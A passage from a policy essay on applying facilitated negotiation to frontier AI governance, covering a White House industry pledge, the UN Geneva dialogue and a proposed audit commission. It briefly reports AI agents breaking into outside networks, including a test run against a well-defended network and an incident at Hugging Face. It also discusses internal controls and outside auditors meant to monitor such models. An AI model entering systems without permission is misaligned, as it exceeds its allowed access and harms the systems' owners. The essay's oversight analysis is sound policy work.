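A conflict assessment takes a few weeks and can be used for any subject. The facial-recognition and copyright talks both suggest that conveners in AI policy need one. However, the interviews become outdated. About six weeks after Colorado's working group voted, for example, a federal court blocked the law that consumer groups would have fallen back on. An assessor should call the main parties again just before bargaining starts and ask whether their prospects have changed.

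Balanced seats are feasible for a national question. There are few enough frontier developers for all of them to attend in person, and a convener can find credible groups to speak for workers, consumers and the businesses that buy AI. Balance is not feasible for a global question, because no 25 people could represent everyone whom a powerful model might affect. A US commission that discusses such a question can recommend what the United States should do, without claiming that the rest of the world has consented.

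Knight's article contains an argument against putting much effort into reaching agreement. She thinks there is already some consensus that AI should be safe and trustworthy, but that "consensus alone does not produce action". In her view, the missing element is capacity, especially independent laboratories that can test companies' claims and networks through which governments can learn from each other.

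The best reply is that the consensus she describes is very general and tends to disappear once someone proposes a rule. The companies and privacy groups in the facial-recognition talks presumably all favored trustworthy technology, but they could not agree on a single case in which a company should need consent. Capacity is also of limited use without an agreement on access. METR had capable staff working on Anthropic's data but still could not publish most of its best evidence. Knight is right that a commission without skilled testers would have to rely on the companies' own claims for a lot, so it should pay for testers first.

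Joint fact-finding therefore needs changes to work for advanced AI policy. The parties can still choose the questions and experts together, but someone they trust has to read the secret records, and every finding should include an expiry date and a list of the models it covers. At a July 2026 discussion summarized by Tanner and colleagues, experts and officials suggested separating what companies disclose to the public from what they show to evaluators. A commission could negotiate whether each company record is made public or shown only to evaluators.

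The single negotiating text needs almost no adaptation for AI policy. It is cheap and quick, and competitors can send their comments to the facilitator without showing them to each other, which is an added advantage in this field.

Package deals work as long as the parties care about different things, as they do on audits and publication. They are less suitable when the harm would be permanent. Germany could pay mining regions for lost jobs, but no payment would compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic. If members accept weaker protection against such a pandemic in return for more money for retraining, they are trading away the safety of people who have no seat in the group. The group could first agree on a short list of protections that nobody may trade, then bargain over the rest. Members will be tempted to put all their demands on that list, but requiring consensus for each item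 should keep it short.

### Triggers, backstops and reviews

The Zero Energy test shows how a contingent agreement on AI might go wrong. Suppose a commission had agreed in April that a developer must give outside security auditors full access once any of its models could break into a well-defended company network without help. In December the coalition would say that GPT-6.2 Astra had done so. OpenAI could object, citing the missing defenders, the disabled safeguards and the setup error. The coalition would reply that someone who stole the model would not leave the safeguards on. Both arguments would have merit, and the agreement would provide no way to decide between them.

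The parties could prevent much of this by specifying whether safeguards are on, what access the model starts with, and how soon the tester must repeat a flawed run. They also need to allow time for preparation, because eight months is not long to train auditors and the clause would be of little use if nobody were available to carry out the duty when it began. The clause would work better with two triggers. The developer would hire auditors and prepare the records when a model beats a weakly defended network, and full access would begin when a model beats a well-defended one.

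Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, makes the most direct challenge to voluntary agreements. He told reporters that the "only way" to reduce AI's harms to Americans is through strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race among developers. If he is right, a commission is at best a distraction.

A defender of commissions can answer that liability and regulation make negotiation more useful. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over its agents' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, and that Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company that can't predict its liability may accept a demanding audit standard to know what courts and regulators will expect. Somebody must also work out the details of any regulation, and Congress has not done so. But Pascal's side has good reason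 to be careful about what it agrees to negotiate, since Colorado's consumer groups bargained away much of their backstop. A commission on audits could rule out any bargain that gives developers immunity from lawsuits.

None of this helps between rival states, because no court or legislature can impose a strict rule on both the United States and China if they fail to agree.

Monitoring depends on access, and outsiders can't count the experiments a laboratory runs on an unreleased model the way Germany's grid regulator can count coal plants. Amodei has proposed giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. ABC News reports no agreement on who would choose the evaluators. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for a year may also start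 to see problems as the staff do. A commission could choose the evaluators, rotate them, and require the company to explain publicly if it takes away an evaluator's badge.

AI agreements need more frequent reviews than environmental agreements. Germany's coal reviews are three years apart, which would be far too long for AI. A review every six months would keep up better, but a union with one AI specialist can't renegotiate everything twice a year, and companies need some stability. The parties could keep the main duties fixed for several years and let a technical group update the tests. They should also decide what happens if a review is late, since Germany's government postponed one. For example, the stricter of two access rules could apply until the review takes place.

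### The White House commitment of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short voluntary pledge at the White House. Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and Trump published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that developers of frontier models should have:

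1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes what they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people.

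The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards and accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that the idea came from a conversation between Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Speaker Johnson at a state dinner the week before. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg circulated the draft and Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed on the text, but their companies did not sign, and neither did anyone representing workers, consumers, safety groups or the states.

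Trump called the pledge "morally binding". Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves questions open. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the public should put "so much faith in self-policing", citing the recent hacking incidents. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the pledged steps or had promised to. Other critics were harsher, as the title of Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) suggests.

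The signatories also disagreed on how much they had achieved. Amodei called the pledge only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The text had no deadlines, but the companies and a White House task force added some on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The companies only "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.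 Still, the signatories went from a general pledge to dated steps in about nine weeks, faster than most of the commissions described earlier could have.

A facilitated process could have made the auditing promise more meaningful. A company could apparently meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor that depends on the company for other work and showing that auditor very little. Critics taking part in the process would have asked who counts as independent, what the auditor may see, and who outside the company learns of a bad result. An assessor would also have asked Microsoft and Amazon privately what kept them from signing.

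But a facilitator could not have given the companies a reason to accept much more than they did. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology, and a strict federal law looked unlikely. In the facial-recognition talks, companies in a similar position refused even modest limits. Unions and safety groups would probably have had to endorse a weak text or walk out. Including them would have taken months, and the White House might have lost interest by then.

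Adding outsiders now would be more practical. The companies have promised to keep meeting about standards, and a neutral facilitator could run some of those meetings with auditors, state officials and critics present. This would also reduce the risk that six competitors meeting on their own break competition law.

### The UN Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international forum on AI to bring together all 193 member states, along with companies, civil society and researchers. Six months of consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. The United States took part at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, gave remarks emphasizing adoption and economic growth.

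The program consisted of plenary sessions on four broad themes, including safety and the gap between countries with and without AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety. Tanner and colleagues don't mention the governments negotiating any text. This isn't surprising for a two-day program, since five-minute speeches from every member state would alone have taken 16 hours.

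People who discussed the meeting at the July event were divided. Some saw it as the first real chance for governments in the global South to influence AI policy, and others found it abstract. Knight had argued beforehand that Geneva's success should depend on whether it left behind lasting ways to learn and act together. It is too early to judge it by that standard, but the UN has so far authorized only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

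In the consultations, governments ranked building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A mediator could use this difference to propose a trade. Richer countries could, for instance, pay for testing laboratories in poorer ones, which would then report serious AI incidents in a common format. But governments can also look for help elsewhere. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, and 24 have joined Pax Silica, a US-led group on chip and AI supply chains. A government that expects aid from one of these has less reason to make concessions at the UN.

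Smaller talks on narrower subjects look more promising. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Amodei thinks the easiest next step would be for both countries to ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, and compares it to Cold War limits on missiles.

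The comparison is weakest on verification. Satellites could count missile silos, but a data center training a better model looks much like one answering customers' questions. A government may also lack a motive to cooperate. Asked about cooperating with China, Trump said, "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" A mediator can help two governments that both fear an accident design an incident channel, but can't do much for a government that expects to win without an agreement. Shared fact-finding on how to verify a limit would be sensible in the meantime, because both governments would need the answer if they changed their minds.

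### An illustration: a commission on independent audits

The following commission is an illustration that nobody has proposed, and its numbers are rough. It would ask who may audit a frontier developer, what the auditor must see, and who receives the findings. These questions are narrow enough to answer in half a year, and the White House pledge and the FRONTIER Act both leave them partly open.

A foundation acceptable to both sides would convene it and hire the facilitator. The commission would have 16 seats:

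- Five for developers, including a smaller company that might have to pay for the same audits.
- Three for government: two state attorneys general and one official from the Commerce Department.
- Four for civil society: two safety groups, a union and a consumer organization.
- Four for others with practical knowledge: two auditing organizations, an insurer, and a hospital or bank that uses frontier models.

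An agreement would need 15 of the 16 votes and a majority in each of the four groups. To reduce the developers' risk under competition law, the commission would recommend a standard to the Commerce Department and the states rather than sign a private pact.

The members would first need to know how many organizations could do a competent audit today, how long one takes, what it costs, and whether two competent auditors reach the same conclusions. To test the last point, the commission could have one team from the developers' list and one from the critics' list separately examine the same company on a narrow question, such as whether it followed its own rules for testing a recent model. Suppose the teams find ten problems between them. If both teams found eight of the ten, an audit requirement would look workable. If they had only two in common, the members should probably improve the method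 before asking anyone to rely on it.

| Weeks | Work |
| --- | --- |
| 1–4 | Conflict assessment, with about 30 interviews |
| 5–6 | Seats, ground rules and terms of access to company records |
| 7–16 | Fact-finding, including eight weeks for the trial audits |
| 17–22 | Bargaining over a single text |
| 23–25 | Members consult their organizations |
| 26 | Final decision and publication |

This schedule is tight. METR's study of Anthropic took about 11 weeks, so each audit team would need more people than METR used, or a smaller task. Twenty-six weeks is also about as long as the 180 days the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department to write its licensing rules, so the commission would have to start before Congress passed the bill for the department to have time to use the result.

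As a backstop, if the commission had no agreement by week 26, its two attorneys general would publish their own audit standard and ask state legislatures to adopt it. The threat is believable because Illinois already requires outside audits. Developers would dislike having to follow different rules in different states, and the attorneys general would know that Congress might override their work. Both sides would therefore have some reason to prefer a deal unless Congress acted first, in which case the commission could advise the Commerce Department on its rules.

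Members would review the standard every six months. They would reopen it within 30 days if an AI model accessed an outside system without permission and a recent audit had missed the weakness that allowed it. If members failed to meet in time, auditors would automatically get the broader of two levels of access until they met.

The facilitator should recommend stopping if any of the following happens:

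- The interviews show that developers and critics both expect to get their way without a deal.
- By week 6, fewer than three developers have agreed to terms of access, or no company has volunteered for the trial.
- A whole group of members walks out, even if the remaining votes would be enough to publish something.
- Developers start citing the commission as a reason for legislators to wait.

If a company uses the talks to delay a bill, this is easy to miss because the meetings themselves may be going well. The ground rules could require members to tell legislators that the talks are no reason for delay. If the company kept using the talks this way, the facilitator could end the commission and publish the trial results for legislators to use.
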